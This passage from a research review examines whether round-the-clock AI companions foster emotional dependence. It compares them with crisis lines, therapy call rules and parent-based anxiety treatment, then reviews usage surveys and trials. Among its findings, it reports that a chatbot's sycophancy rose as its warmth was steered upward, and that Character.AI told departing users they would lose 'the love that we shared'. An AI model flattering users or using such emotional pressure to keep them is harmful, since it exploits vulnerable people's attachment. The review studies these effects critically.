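Only one of the studies here randomly varied access to helpers. Schema therapy is a long treatment for personality disorders, and its developers thought patients should be able to call their therapist in a crisis outside office hours, partly to counter the belief that nobody cares about them. In *Implementation of outpatient schema therapy for borderline personality disorder*, Nadort, Arntz and colleagues (2009) tested whether this was necessary for patients with that disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships and often self-harm. At eight Dutch treatment centres, half of the therapists, chosen at random, offered out-of-hours calls. After 18 months, 42% of the 62 patients had recovered, and the researchers found no added benefit from the calls on any measure.

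*Wild at heart and weird on top* (Nadort, 2012) reports that after three years, 48% of patients with out-of-hours calls had recovered, against 50% of those without. There was also no detectable difference between the groups in dropout or in patients' ratings of their relationship with the therapist.

The trial had so few patients that it could reliably detect only a medium-to-large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio for recovery ran from about 0.4 to 4.2, so the true odds could have been four times as high in one group as in the other. For example, half the patients could have recovered in one group and about 80% in the other. The average difference in symptom scores was close to zero, which makes a very large effect unlikely. Nadort notes that the trial did not show the groups to be equivalent, but recommends dropping the calls because it found no benefit large enough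 to justify them.

The trial is no better at ruling out harm, but it found none. If access to a therapist at night had made patients much less able to cope, more of them should have stayed ill, and there was no sign of this. But Nadort did not measure dependence directly, and a patient could recover from the disorder while still relying heavily on her therapist.

Nine of the 31 patients who had the number never rang it out of hours in three years, and eleven rang between one and 20 times. The median was ten calls. The heaviest user rang either 119 or 199 times; the thesis gives both figures. These patients all had the same serious diagnosis and the same offer of access, but most used it sparingly, so availability alone did not make people frequent callers.

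More patients dropped out than in an earlier trial of the therapy. Nadort suspects the cause was another change, the cut from two sessions a week to one after the first year, whether or not the patient was ready. This is a guess from comparing two trials, but it fits Winnicott's view that a helper should withdraw only as fast as the person can bear. By the same reasoning, the Australian proposal to taper calls would need to follow the caller's progress.

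### Rules for phone coaching

Dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT) also lets patients ring between sessions, but has firmer rules about what the calls are for. The American psychologist Marsha Linehan developed DBT for chronically suicidal people. A patient rings for help using a skill learned in treatment, such as getting through an urge without acting on it, or to repair a rift with the therapist. The call is usually short, and the therapist keeps it to what the patient can do next.

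Under the best-known rule, a patient who has the urge to harm herself should call her therapist before she acts on it. If she has already harmed herself, she may not call the therapist for the next 24 hours unless her life is in danger, although she keeps her ordinary appointments and can still get medical care. Linehan reasoned that a warm conversation just after self-harm might reward it, while a conversation beforehand rewards asking for help early.

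On this reasoning, more calls can be a good sign. One of Middleton's interviewees had begun ringing Lifeline often because a counsellor advised her to call at the first warning signs rather than wait until she felt suicidal. Counting calls alone would not distinguish her from people whose calling was out of control.

DBT therapists also observe their own limits. One may take calls until midnight and another until nine, and either may change the hours if the calls become a burden. Linehan advised therapists to be honest that these limits are for their own sake, not the patient's. The limits protect the treatment, because a therapist who resents a patient may give worse help or stop treating her. If a patient calls too often, she and the therapist work on it in their sessions, and the therapist may schedule some calls so that she does not need a crisis to get one.

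Nadort found similar worries among Dutch therapists, a few of whom refused to join the schema therapy study because they feared being overloaded. Of those who took part, some were glad to offer the calls and others found them too demanding.

Randomised trials support DBT as a package, but they have not isolated the effects of the 24-hour rule or the therapists' limits. The rules are therefore based on clinical experience and on learning theory, which predicts that people do more of whatever brings relief or attention.

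### The reassurance loop

The same theory explains how reassurance seeking sustains itself. When the payroll clerk gets scared at 2 a.m., she asks whether people get dismissed for such mistakes. The reply is that they rarely do, and within minutes she feels better. Because asking brought relief, she is likely to ask again, and sooner, the next time she is scared. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, in which an action becomes more frequent because it removes something unpleasant.

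Her relief fades because she wanted certainty, which no answer can give her. She begins to wonder whether she described the mistake properly, or whether mentioning the overpaid bonus would have changed the reply, and each doubt gives her something new to ask. Because she always asks, she never tests her prediction the way a patient in exposure treatment does. She may also come to trust her own judgement less, since every calm night seems to have depended on somebody else's.

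*Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy* (Lucock, Morley and colleagues, 1997) followed patients whose doctors had looked into their stomachs with a camera and found nothing serious. The result reduced their worry at first. Among patients who were generally anxious about their health, worry had risen again within a day and was still elevated a year later. Patients with little health anxiety stayed reassured.

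For most people, a good answer settles the question, so a helper who gives one at 2 a.m. is useful. The loop of repeated questions arises only in people whom an answer doesn't satisfy for long, so this evidence favours the narrower claim that constant availability is a hazard for people prone to reassurance seeking. It does not show that repeated answers made anyone more anxious than a single answer would have.

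The Lifeline interviews include a similar case. The man who got half an hour of relief and phoned again a few hours later also said that he had told one counsellor the same story a hundred times. His calls may have been closer to rumination, which is dwelling on something painful without reaching a conclusion, than to questions about a feared event. Either way, calling gave him brief relief, and he could call again when it wore off.

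### What happens when families stop accommodating

Relatives are often the first to offer reassurance. They practise "family accommodation" when they change their own behaviour to spare an anxious person distress. For example, a father might answer the same question about burglars every night, sleep beside his daughter, or order for her in restaurants because she is afraid to speak. Most parents of anxious children do some of this. A meta-analysis of OCD studies by Wu, McGuire and colleagues (2016) found a correlation of about 0.4 between accommodation and symptom severity. The direction of causation is unclear, because more frightened children also draw more help from their parents.

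Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE), a treatment in which the therapist works only with the parents, provides better evidence. Parents learn to show that they accept the fear as real and are confident that the child can cope with it. They choose one accommodation to reduce and tell the child beforehand what will change. The father might explain that he will answer the burglar question once at bedtime and then not again until morning. The plan covers only what he does, so his daughter may keep asking, and he does not punish her or argue with her.

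Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020) compared SPACE with cognitive behavioural therapy for the child, the standard talking treatment for anxiety, in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*. They randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders to 12 weekly sessions of one treatment or the other. Only the parents saw a therapist in the SPACE group. SPACE was no worse than cognitive behavioural therapy, within a margin the researchers had set in advance, whether clinicians, parents or children rated the anxiety. Accommodation fell in both groups, but more with SPACE.

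The children in the SPACE group improved without any treatment of their own. Reduced accommodation may have been the cause, but the trial doesn't prove it. The parents also learned to express confidence in their children, which could have helped by itself, and there was no untreated group to show how many children would have recovered anyway. But earlier trials had found the standard treatment better than waiting, so time alone probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

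### What carries over to a machine

Much of the case for limiting human services is about protecting the helpers and the other people waiting. In 2014 Lifeline answered 83% of its crisis calls, so a frequent caller could keep someone else from getting through. An AI companion has no queue and does not tire, so a developer who wanted to ration it would need to show that rationing helps the user. The companion also could not follow Linehan's advice to be honest about its own limits, because it has no tiredness to disclose.

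Human services also had obstacles that AI companions lack. Lifeline's callers sometimes waited on hold, then had to explain themselves to a stranger, usually within half an hour. A Dutch patient who rang her therapist at night knew that she was disturbing someone, which may be why nine patients never did. The Dutch trial found no harm from this kind of access, but that doesn't establish that a helper is safe when people can contact it at night without feeling guilty.

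Heavy users of AI companions, like frequent helpline callers, probably have serious needs. If the two groups are alike, many of these users will be ill or isolated, and some will be suicidal. LifeLine International warns that punitive refusals and discretionary limits could harm frequent callers, but that leaving their calling unmanaged could too. It recommends talking openly with people about their calling pattern, which a companion could do only if it remembered earlier conversations.

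The reassurance loop should carry over to AI companions too, since it depends on how quickly relief comes and how soon it fades. The man who rang Lifeline waited two or three hours between calls, while the clerk can ask again in seconds. Researchers have not yet tested Zaboski and colleagues' prediction that this weakens learning.

The reasoning behind the 24-hour rule applies less neatly to AI companions, because it concerns attention that a person can get only by being in crisis. A companion that gives the clerk as much attention when she talks about her garden as when she panics creates no incentive to panic, but one that becomes noticeably warmer when she is desperate could reward desperation, just as a therapist might.

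SPACE may be the most useful comparison, because the parents stayed available throughout. They lived with their children and comforted them, and changed only particular responses to fear. This suggests that a helper could stop reinforcing a repeated worry without becoming unavailable at night. How a model should do this is a harder question. If it won't answer a second time, the clerk can open another app, whereas a child whose father won't answer again has few other people to ask.

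## Who leans on AI companions, and how heavily?

A small minority of Lifeline's callers made most of its calls. AI companions may have a similar group of very heavy users, but outsiders can't easily count them because surveys define companionship differently and companies hold most of the usage records.

### How many people use AI for support or company?

In the United States, about one adult in ten uses a chatbot for emotional support, and fewer use one for company. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 and reported their chatbot use by purpose in *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 13- to 17-year-olds from the previous autumn.

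Other surveys produce much larger figures by asking broader questions. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts people who use AI for amusement or personal advice, as well as those who want company when they feel lonely. Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) includes advice on life decisions among social uses. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* describes a survey by independent researcher Walter Pasquarelli that covered any experience of using chatbots for companionship.

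| What the survey counted | Who answered | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever using chatbots for companionship | US adults | 4% | Pew Research Center |
| Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | US adults | 10% | Pew Research Center |
| Having used chatbots for emotional support or advice | US teenagers | 12% | McClain and colleagues |
| Social, emotional and personal uses, including entertainment | US adults | 27% | Imagining the Digital Future Center |
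| Social uses in the past four months, including life advice | Adults in four English-speaking countries | 26–30% | Folk and Dunn |
| Some experience of chatbots for companionship | US and UK adults aged 18 to 34 | Nearly 80% | Axios |

The last figure is weak evidence about attachment. In Pasquarelli's survey, fewer than 10% of people aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate. The use of chatbots for emotional support also varies widely with age. Pew Research Center found that 20% of adults under 30 had used them this way, compared with 2% of those aged 65 or over.

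The share of American adults who seek company from a chatbot every day must be smaller than the 4% who ever do. Daily use for any purpose is more common. In the same survey, Pew Research Center found that 24% of adults used chatbots daily and 4% almost constantly. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reported that nearly a third of teenagers did so daily. These figures include homework, office work and looking things up.

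*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) reports how often people use AI for company, based on a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. Of the 168 who had used AI for company or reassurance, or to share feelings, in the past three months, 26% did so on at least five days a week and 36% less than once a week. The researchers recruited people through community health centres, so these proportions may not hold for the city as a whole.

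Most of those 168 people were not using a product built for companionship. The most common choice was Doubao, a general assistant, which 84% used. Many people on companion apps, meanwhile, have other purposes. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, yet 51% described their most-used chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Some may have been describing the character's role in a story, and others may have come for entertainment and grown attached. An app's subscriber count is therefore a poor measure of how many people lean on AI.

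### How much of the use comes from heavy users?

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025), by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, is the largest published study of emotional use. The researchers ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or dependence, and collected 4,076 survey responses from users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the strongest cues, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence.

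This resembles the pattern among helpline callers. The cause is uncertain here too, because someone who is becoming dependent will use ChatGPT more. Phang and colleagues focused on people who used ChatGPT's voice mode and deliberately included some of its heaviest users. Their sample is good for describing such people, but not for estimating how common they are.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company was looking for people who seemed attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

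The company gave the same percentage for users whose conversations contained explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, so the two estimates are easy to confuse. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, for example, cites 0.15% as the share of users with signs of severe mental distress.

The attachment estimate could be too high or too low. Because the condition is so rare, even a small error rate could inflate the estimate. If OpenAI's classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary user in a thousand, those mistakes would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. The classifier would also miss a user who has stopped seeing friends but never mentions it in a chat, and a weekly figure leaves out people whose attachment shows up in some other week.

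Data from companion apps are scarcer. The best available are the chat histories donated by 237 of Zhang and colleagues' participants, which contain 464,687 messages in 4,664 sessions, an average of about 2,000 messages per person and 100 per session. A few very long histories could be raising the averages, and people willing to donate their chats may differ from those who are not. Intuition Robotics, which makes a companion robot for older people called ElliQ, told Axios that its users average 50 interactions a day. Some of those are about medication or exercise, so the figure does not measure how much company people seek.

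Message counts also don't convert neatly into hours. Companies could calculate from their time stamps how long people spend with companions and how often they write at 2 a.m., but companies have published little of these figures. Most of what outsiders know about night use comes from people who complain of losing sleep.

### Does loneliness lead to use, or use to loneliness?

A lonely person might use a companion more for several reasons. Loneliness might cause the use, as when the payroll clerk's friend moves to another city and she starts talking to her companion in the evenings because she misses him. The use might also cause the loneliness, if she enjoys the companion so much that she turns down the Saturday walk several times and her friend stops inviting her. Loneliness and use can also increase each other, and depression could produce both by keeping her at home.

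All of these would look alike in a survey taken at one moment, and Zhang and colleagues' study has this limitation. It found that people who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on wellbeing than other Character.AI users who used chatbots just as intensely. The gap was 0.22 points in a separate analysis that accounted for how many close friends and relatives people had, but not for how intensely they used chatbots. The two figures are therefore not strictly comparable, but they suggest that some of the gap reflects the social lives people already had.

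Across the sample, people who used chatbots more intensely reported higher wellbeing. "Intensity" here combines how often people use chatbots with how much they care about them, so it isn't a measure of hours. Zhang and colleagues describe the link between companionship and low wellbeing as stronger among intense users. Their coefficients show that the gap widened because intense users with other purposes reported higher wellbeing, while wellbeing among people who mainly wanted companionship was about the same however intense their use. This difference appeared in only one of the study's three measures of companionship.

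Repeated surveys can show whether emotional isolation or chatbot use changed first. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. Of the 2,149 people who answered at least once, 979 answered all four times (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated four months after that.

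The second result appeared only when Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a significant loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to a general sense of connection being more stable and so harder to shift. That is plausible, but a single question is also more affected by chance variation. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

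Knowing which change came first doesn't establish the cause either. Folk and Dunn tracked major events such as breakups and moves, but they would have missed a slowly fading friendship. That could lead someone to use a chatbot in March and feel isolated by July, even if the chatbot had no effect.

Research on teenagers also suggests that distress leads to chatbot use more than the reverse. The scoping review describes a study by Huang and colleagues that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression at the first survey predicted dependence on chatbots at the second, partly because distressed teenagers wanted to escape their problems, but dependence at the first survey did not predict later anxiety or depression. The review also cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers by Dong and colleagues, which found that loneliness and chatbot use predicted each other. Together, these studies make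 it fairly likely that distress leads people to use chatbots, but the evidence that chatbots then make people lonelier is less consistent.

Random assignment is the best way to separate the two, because it makes the groups alike on average before anyone starts using a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used this method and found no significant overall effect on loneliness.

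*How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then asked 110 of them to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, people saw the new chatbot differently from their own companion. From the third week, these impressions began to converge, and how people saw their own companion strongly predicted how they came to see the new one.

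This matters for the hazard claim because participants used the new chatbot for only one session a week. People who are used to AI companions evidently don't need round-the-clock access to start seeing another chatbot as one. They may carry a way of relating from one system to the next, in which case limiting one product's hours would do little to change it. But everyone in the study already had a companion, so it can't show how a first bond forms, and seeing a chatbot as a companion is not the same as depending on it.

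### What do heavy users say they have lost?

Posts on Reddit contain the most detailed accounts of heavy use. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analysed 318 posts from a Character.AI forum, all by people who appeared to be between 13 and 17. One teenager had spent 89 hours on the app in a week, almost 13 hours a day. Another skipped meals, slept badly and lay in bed absorbed in stories with the bots. Others wrote that they had missed classes, seen their grades fall or given up drawing. One had stopped replying to the friend who first recommended the app.

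In 19% of the posts, teenagers were frustrated with their own use, often because they wanted to cut down and couldn't. About 13% described putting Character.AI ahead of everything else, 8% described losing relationships or becoming more isolated, and 5% described quitting and going back. Some repeatedly deleted the app and reinstalled it whenever they felt low. Together, these posts cover all three parts of emotional dependence, though a single post might mention only one.

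Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found similar experiences in a study not limited to teenagers, *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*. They studied 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums in which people described themselves as addicted. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots dominating the person's thoughts or behaviour, 32% conflict with other parts of life, and 23% failed attempts to cut down.

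Escapist role-play was a more common form of this than companionship. Shen, Huang and colleagues classed 125 entries as role-play, in which people became absorbed in fictional worlds, 86 as attachment to a companion, and 13 as endlessly pursuing questions. They argue that in all three, people get exactly what they want with almost no effort. Tireless availability also means a story never has to end. The reassurance loop described earlier doesn't explain this kind of use, because a person can stay up until 4 a.m. simply wanting to know what happens next.

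Availability is also hard to separate from the other features of these products. One user, who struggled with self-esteem, liked having someone there at all hours and being "complimented endlessly". Character.AI warned users who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared". Someone who finds it hard to leave might be responding to the constant availability, the compliments or the warning.

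Neither study can show how common such problems are, because the researchers searched for them. Namvarpour and colleagues looked for words such as "addict", "obsess", "quit" and "unhealthy", so a teenager who used Character.AI briefly and without trouble had little chance of appearing. People who post in a support forum have also noticed a problem and want to discuss it. These samples probably exaggerate distress among users generally, but they could also leave out the worst cases, such as people who see nothing wrong or have stopped talking to anyone, even online.

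Another weakness of the percentages is that they count only what people chose to mention, so a post that doesn't mention sleep may still come from someone who sleeps badly. Nobody checked the claims against school records or screen-time data. The posts about Character.AI date from January 2023 to April 2025, and the company began restricting open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. The posts are good evidence that some teenagers had serious trouble with an earlier version of the product, and of what that trouble was like.

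The posts also contain some evidence about recovery. In 6% of them, teenagers used the app less after making friends, starting a relationship or becoming busier with other things. Several of these teenagers hadn't deliberately decided to stop. In another 5%, teenagers left because stricter content filters had made the conversations dull. The first group fits the idea that people use companions to fill a gap, and that at least some rely on them less when they find something better.

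### Do isolated people carry most of the risk?

A teenager with no friends to go back to would find that kind of recovery harder. In *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (Nature Human Behaviour, September 2026), Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan argue that companions may help people who already have strong relationships and harm those who do not. As SmarterArticles (2026) summarises the reasoning in *The Loneliness Divide*, someone with close friends might use a companion to rehearse a difficult conversation. Someone without them is more likely to use it in place of people, gets less practice at dealing with people, and finds the next conversation harder. Zhang, Zhang and Liu call this loss of skill "social deskilling".

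Research on the early internet offers a precedent. In 2002, the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues reported that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. SmarterArticles points out that early internet users who withdrew into chat rooms were at least talking to other people, whereas an AI companion offers no human contact. The same research also gives reason for caution, because the harm that Kraut's team had first found among new internet users in the 1990s had largely disappeared when they followed up the same households.

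The September paper is a framework built on existing studies, with no new data. It starts from the idea that isolated people are more likely to seek company from AI, which has reasonable support. In Guangzhou, 33% of the people who used AI for company had few friends or relatives to turn to, compared with 17% of the people who didn't use it for company. SmarterArticles also cites a 2024 study by Maples and colleagues in which 90% of 1,006 students who used Replika were lonely.

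The tendency is weaker than these figures suggest, though. Among Zhang and colleagues' Character.AI users, people whose social networks were one standard deviation smaller were only about 3 percentage points more likely to name companionship as their main purpose. Single people were slightly less likely to name it than people with partners. Even in Guangzhou, two-thirds of those who used AI for company had adequate networks by the study's measure. If every user faced the same risk, most of the people harmed would not be isolated.

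The inequality argument also requires isolated users to fare worse. In the Guangzhou data, however, people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, and the difference was larger among people with relatively weak networks. Chen and colleagues measured loneliness on a scale from 3 to 9 and adjusted for factors including age, income, health, bereavement and confidence with smartphones. The difference was 1.6 points among people with relatively weak networks and 0.7 points among those with relatively strong ones.

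This doesn't show that AI made anyone less lonely. Well-connected people were less lonely to begin with, so they had less room to improve. People who tried AI but quit more than three months earlier because it made them feel worse would count as non-users, which would make the remaining users look better off. But any such explanation has to account for a large gap in the opposite direction from the one the argument predicts.

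Dependence complicates the result. Chen and colleagues measured it on a five-point scale by asking users whether they felt unsettled when the AI was unavailable, found it hard to limit their conversations, or needed it to manage their emotions. Each additional point of dependence was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness, while how often people used AI had no clear relationship with loneliness. A user two points higher on dependence would be about 1.5 points lonelier, close to the whole difference between users and non-users with weak networks.

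Dependence was also somewhat more common among people with weaker social networks. Isolated older people might therefore include both the users who benefit most from an AI companion and those most likely to become dependent on it, and averages would hide the second group. The causal direction is still unclear, because the loneliest users have the most reason to cling to whatever comforts them.

In their study of Character.AI, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that the gap in wellbeing between companionship users and others was larger for people with small networks. But having a large network made less difference to wellbeing among intense users, and they suggest that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of friendship. A more hopeful interpretation of the same statistic is that intense use went with higher wellbeing most strongly among people who had few friends. The data can't distinguish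 between these interpretations.

Trials with older people have so far been encouraging but limited. Fortune (2026) mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and loneliness declined. As with Lifeline's scheduled calls, some participants might have become less lonely without the chatbot.

None of these studies measured social deskilling, which would probably take years to appear. A 75-year-old widower is much less vulnerable to it than a 14-year-old, because he learned to make friends long ago. The September paper singles out young people as less able to recognise a companion's limitations, and the Reddit posts are consistent with that concern. Testing for deskilling would mean following isolated teenagers for several years and recording whether the heaviest users of companions become less willing to start a conversation, join a group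 or stay friends with someone after an argument.

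## Do experiments show that contact causes dependence?

Experiments avoid the main weakness of the surveys by randomly assigning people to chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this with 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI.

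### Turning a chatbot's warmth up and down

Kirk and colleagues varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was, meaning how much it acted to build a bond with the user. At its warmest, it joked, claimed feelings and experiences, confided in the user and showed a personal interest in them. The researchers controlled this behavior with a steering vector, a list of numbers that alters how the model processes text. A written instruction can also make a model behave this way, but users can then talk it into behaving differently.

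A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers before producing the next word. The team collected thousands of pairs of replies to the same message, one relationship-seeking and one detached. They then trained a vector, *v*, so that adding it to the activations at one layer made the warm reply more likely and subtracting it made the detached reply more likely. During a conversation, the activations *h* at that layer become

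*h* + λ*v*

where λ is the dose. At λ = 0, the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, behaves as usual. Participants got one of five doses, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm).

In a preliminary study, 297 people found that the model's warmth rose steadily with the dose, while its replies stayed coherent. The vector was also hard to override. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner, its score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given only written instructions.

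The model's sycophancy score also rose with its warmth, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5 on a separate test that covered a slightly wider range than the trials. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore be an effect of flattery.

For the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Researchers randomly assigned the dose, the topic (personal and emotional matters or British policy), and whether the chatbot remembered participants through summaries of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session with the chatbot and answered more questions about a month later.

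### Less appeal, more attachment

At first, people who had a relationship-seeking version rated it 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than people who had a relationship-avoiding version rated theirs. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to four points, as ratings fell slightly for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the relationship-avoiding ones. The two groups found their versions equally helpful throughout.

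Attachment did not fade in the same way. The trial measured separation distress by asking participants every Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Averaged over the month, distress was six points higher with relationship-seeking versions. It also rose by about two points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so part of it may be a response to the ending rather than a sign of a steadily growing bond.

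The effects were strongest at a moderate dose, λ = 0.5. People liked the warmest version less and became less attached to it, perhaps because it seemed too emotional for a machine. Slightly toning down a gushing companion could therefore make its users more attached to it. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28, more than halfway from Llama's usual manner to the dose with the strongest effects.

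At the end of the month, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, then let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% chose to do it. This group had reported much more separation distress than the rest (66 points versus 36).

Some people who said goodbye to the AI may just have been polite. People who had the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often, and the rate did not differ significantly overall between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

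The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour did. Reliance meant acting on the chatbot's advice or wishing to consult it between sessions. It was about nine points higher among people who discussed personal matters than among those who discussed policy, and the gap grew over the month. Relationship-seeking behaviour added fewer than three points. People might therefore rely more on a plain assistant they consult about their marriage than on a charming one they ask about tax policy.

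Memory made little difference, although participants could easily tell whether the chatbot remembered them. They rated its memory at 84 points with the summaries and 33 without. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and slightly more conscious, but had no detectable effect on how much participants liked it or on their mental health. Relationship-seeking versions without memory also seemed more personal than they were, so warmth may partly substitute for being remembered.

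These results count against the idea that a forgetful companion is much safer, at least over a month of short conversations. They are weaker evidence about a product that can recall years of someone's life. The payroll clerk might also use memory for a kind of help that nobody in the trial was looking for, since a chatbot that recalled her last eight nights could point out the pattern.

### Did the conversations do people any good?

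The trial found no benefit to wellbeing from relationship-seeking behaviour. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. After four weeks, emotional health was the same with the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, and the estimate ruled out a difference of more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Social health did not differ significantly either.

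Relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the personal conversations did no harm, because people who had them for a month ended up about as well as people who had one session. Those who spent the month on policy ended up slightly better.

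Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations may take up time people could have spent on something more useful. The finding is surprising because few people would expect arguing with a chatbot about policy to be good for them. People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

The same weakness affects the trial's evidence about the amount of contact. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session, but people willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday may be readier to bond with it. A less direct comparison, of effects within each trial, avoids this problem. Relationship-seeking versions made people about six points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future in the four-week trial, but had no significant effect in the single-session trial.

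The dose was assigned at random in both trials, so the contrast suggests that warmth matters more when people encounter it repeatedly. But the four-week group answered on the day of their last conversation, while the single-session group answered a month after their only one, when any effect could have worn off.

### Wanting without liking

Kirk and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from addiction research between "liking," the pleasure something gives, and "wanting," the drive to get more of it. The two usually go together, as when someone returns to a restaurant because the food was good. In addiction they can separate, so that a smoker craves cigarettes he no longer enjoys. The clerk would show the same split if her urge to open the app each night grew while its answers comforted her less.

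To look for this, the researchers measured how each person's ratings changed over the month. They used ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was to represent liking, and sadness at the end of each week to represent wanting. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more and wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that dependency is forming.

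This label is stronger than the evidence. The classification depends on the direction of each change, so small changes can put someone in the group. Being sad that something is over is different from being driven to seek it. Participants had a fixed schedule and couldn't open the chatbot whenever they wanted, so the trial could not show whether anyone would try to stay away and fail. Emotional dependence, as defined earlier, also requires loss of control and the crowding out of other support, which this measure doesn't capture.

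Liking can also fall while attachment grows in healthy relationships. A couple may find each other less exciting after ten years and miss each other more. Kirk and colleagues consider this explanation, but point out that people also felt less understood by the chatbot over the weeks, whereas understanding should deepen in a good relationship. That feeling fell by less than two points a week, which supports their view only modestly. People's stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future is better evidence of wanting, though it is also self-reported.

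### One extra person in 23

The paper expresses the risk as a "number needed to harm", the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be harmed. Harm here means fitting the pattern of rising wanting and falling liking. The odds of this were 1.28 times as high with relationship-seeking versions as with relationship-avoiding ones.

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. To turn the ratio into a number of people, suppose that 21% of those with a relationship-avoiding version fit the pattern. This figure is only an illustration, set a little below the 23% found among all participants.

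- The starting odds are 0.21 ÷ 0.79, or about 0.266.
- Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of about 0.340.
- Converting back to a probability gives 0.340 ÷ 1.340, or about 25.4%.
- The increase is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23.

In a group of 23 people, about five would fit the pattern with a cold chatbot and about six with a warm one. The number needed to harm was also 23 for discussing personal matters instead of policy. For people who had both a relationship-seeking version and personal conversations, compared with people who had neither, the odds ratio was 1.70 and the number needed to harm was 11. Of the conditions in the trial, this combination is the most similar to how people use AI companions.

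The figure of 23 is quite uncertain, and the true number could be much larger. Kirk and colleagues tested only for an increase in risk and got a p-value of 0.025, so a conventional 95% confidence interval would only just exclude no effect. The evidence for the combined figure is stronger (p = 0.002).

Neither number measures how many people AI companions harm. Both compare against a deliberately cold chatbot, and the figure of 11 compares personal talk with a warm chatbot to policy debates with a cold one. A comparison with no chatbot, or with an evening spent with a friend, could give a different result. The clerk's risk might also be higher than the average in the trial, which recruited from the general population and was not designed to study people prone to reassurance seeking.

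### People who chose to talk more

A four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in 2025 produced more worrying results about heavy use than about chatbot design. Its 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. As Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano describe in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, the researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

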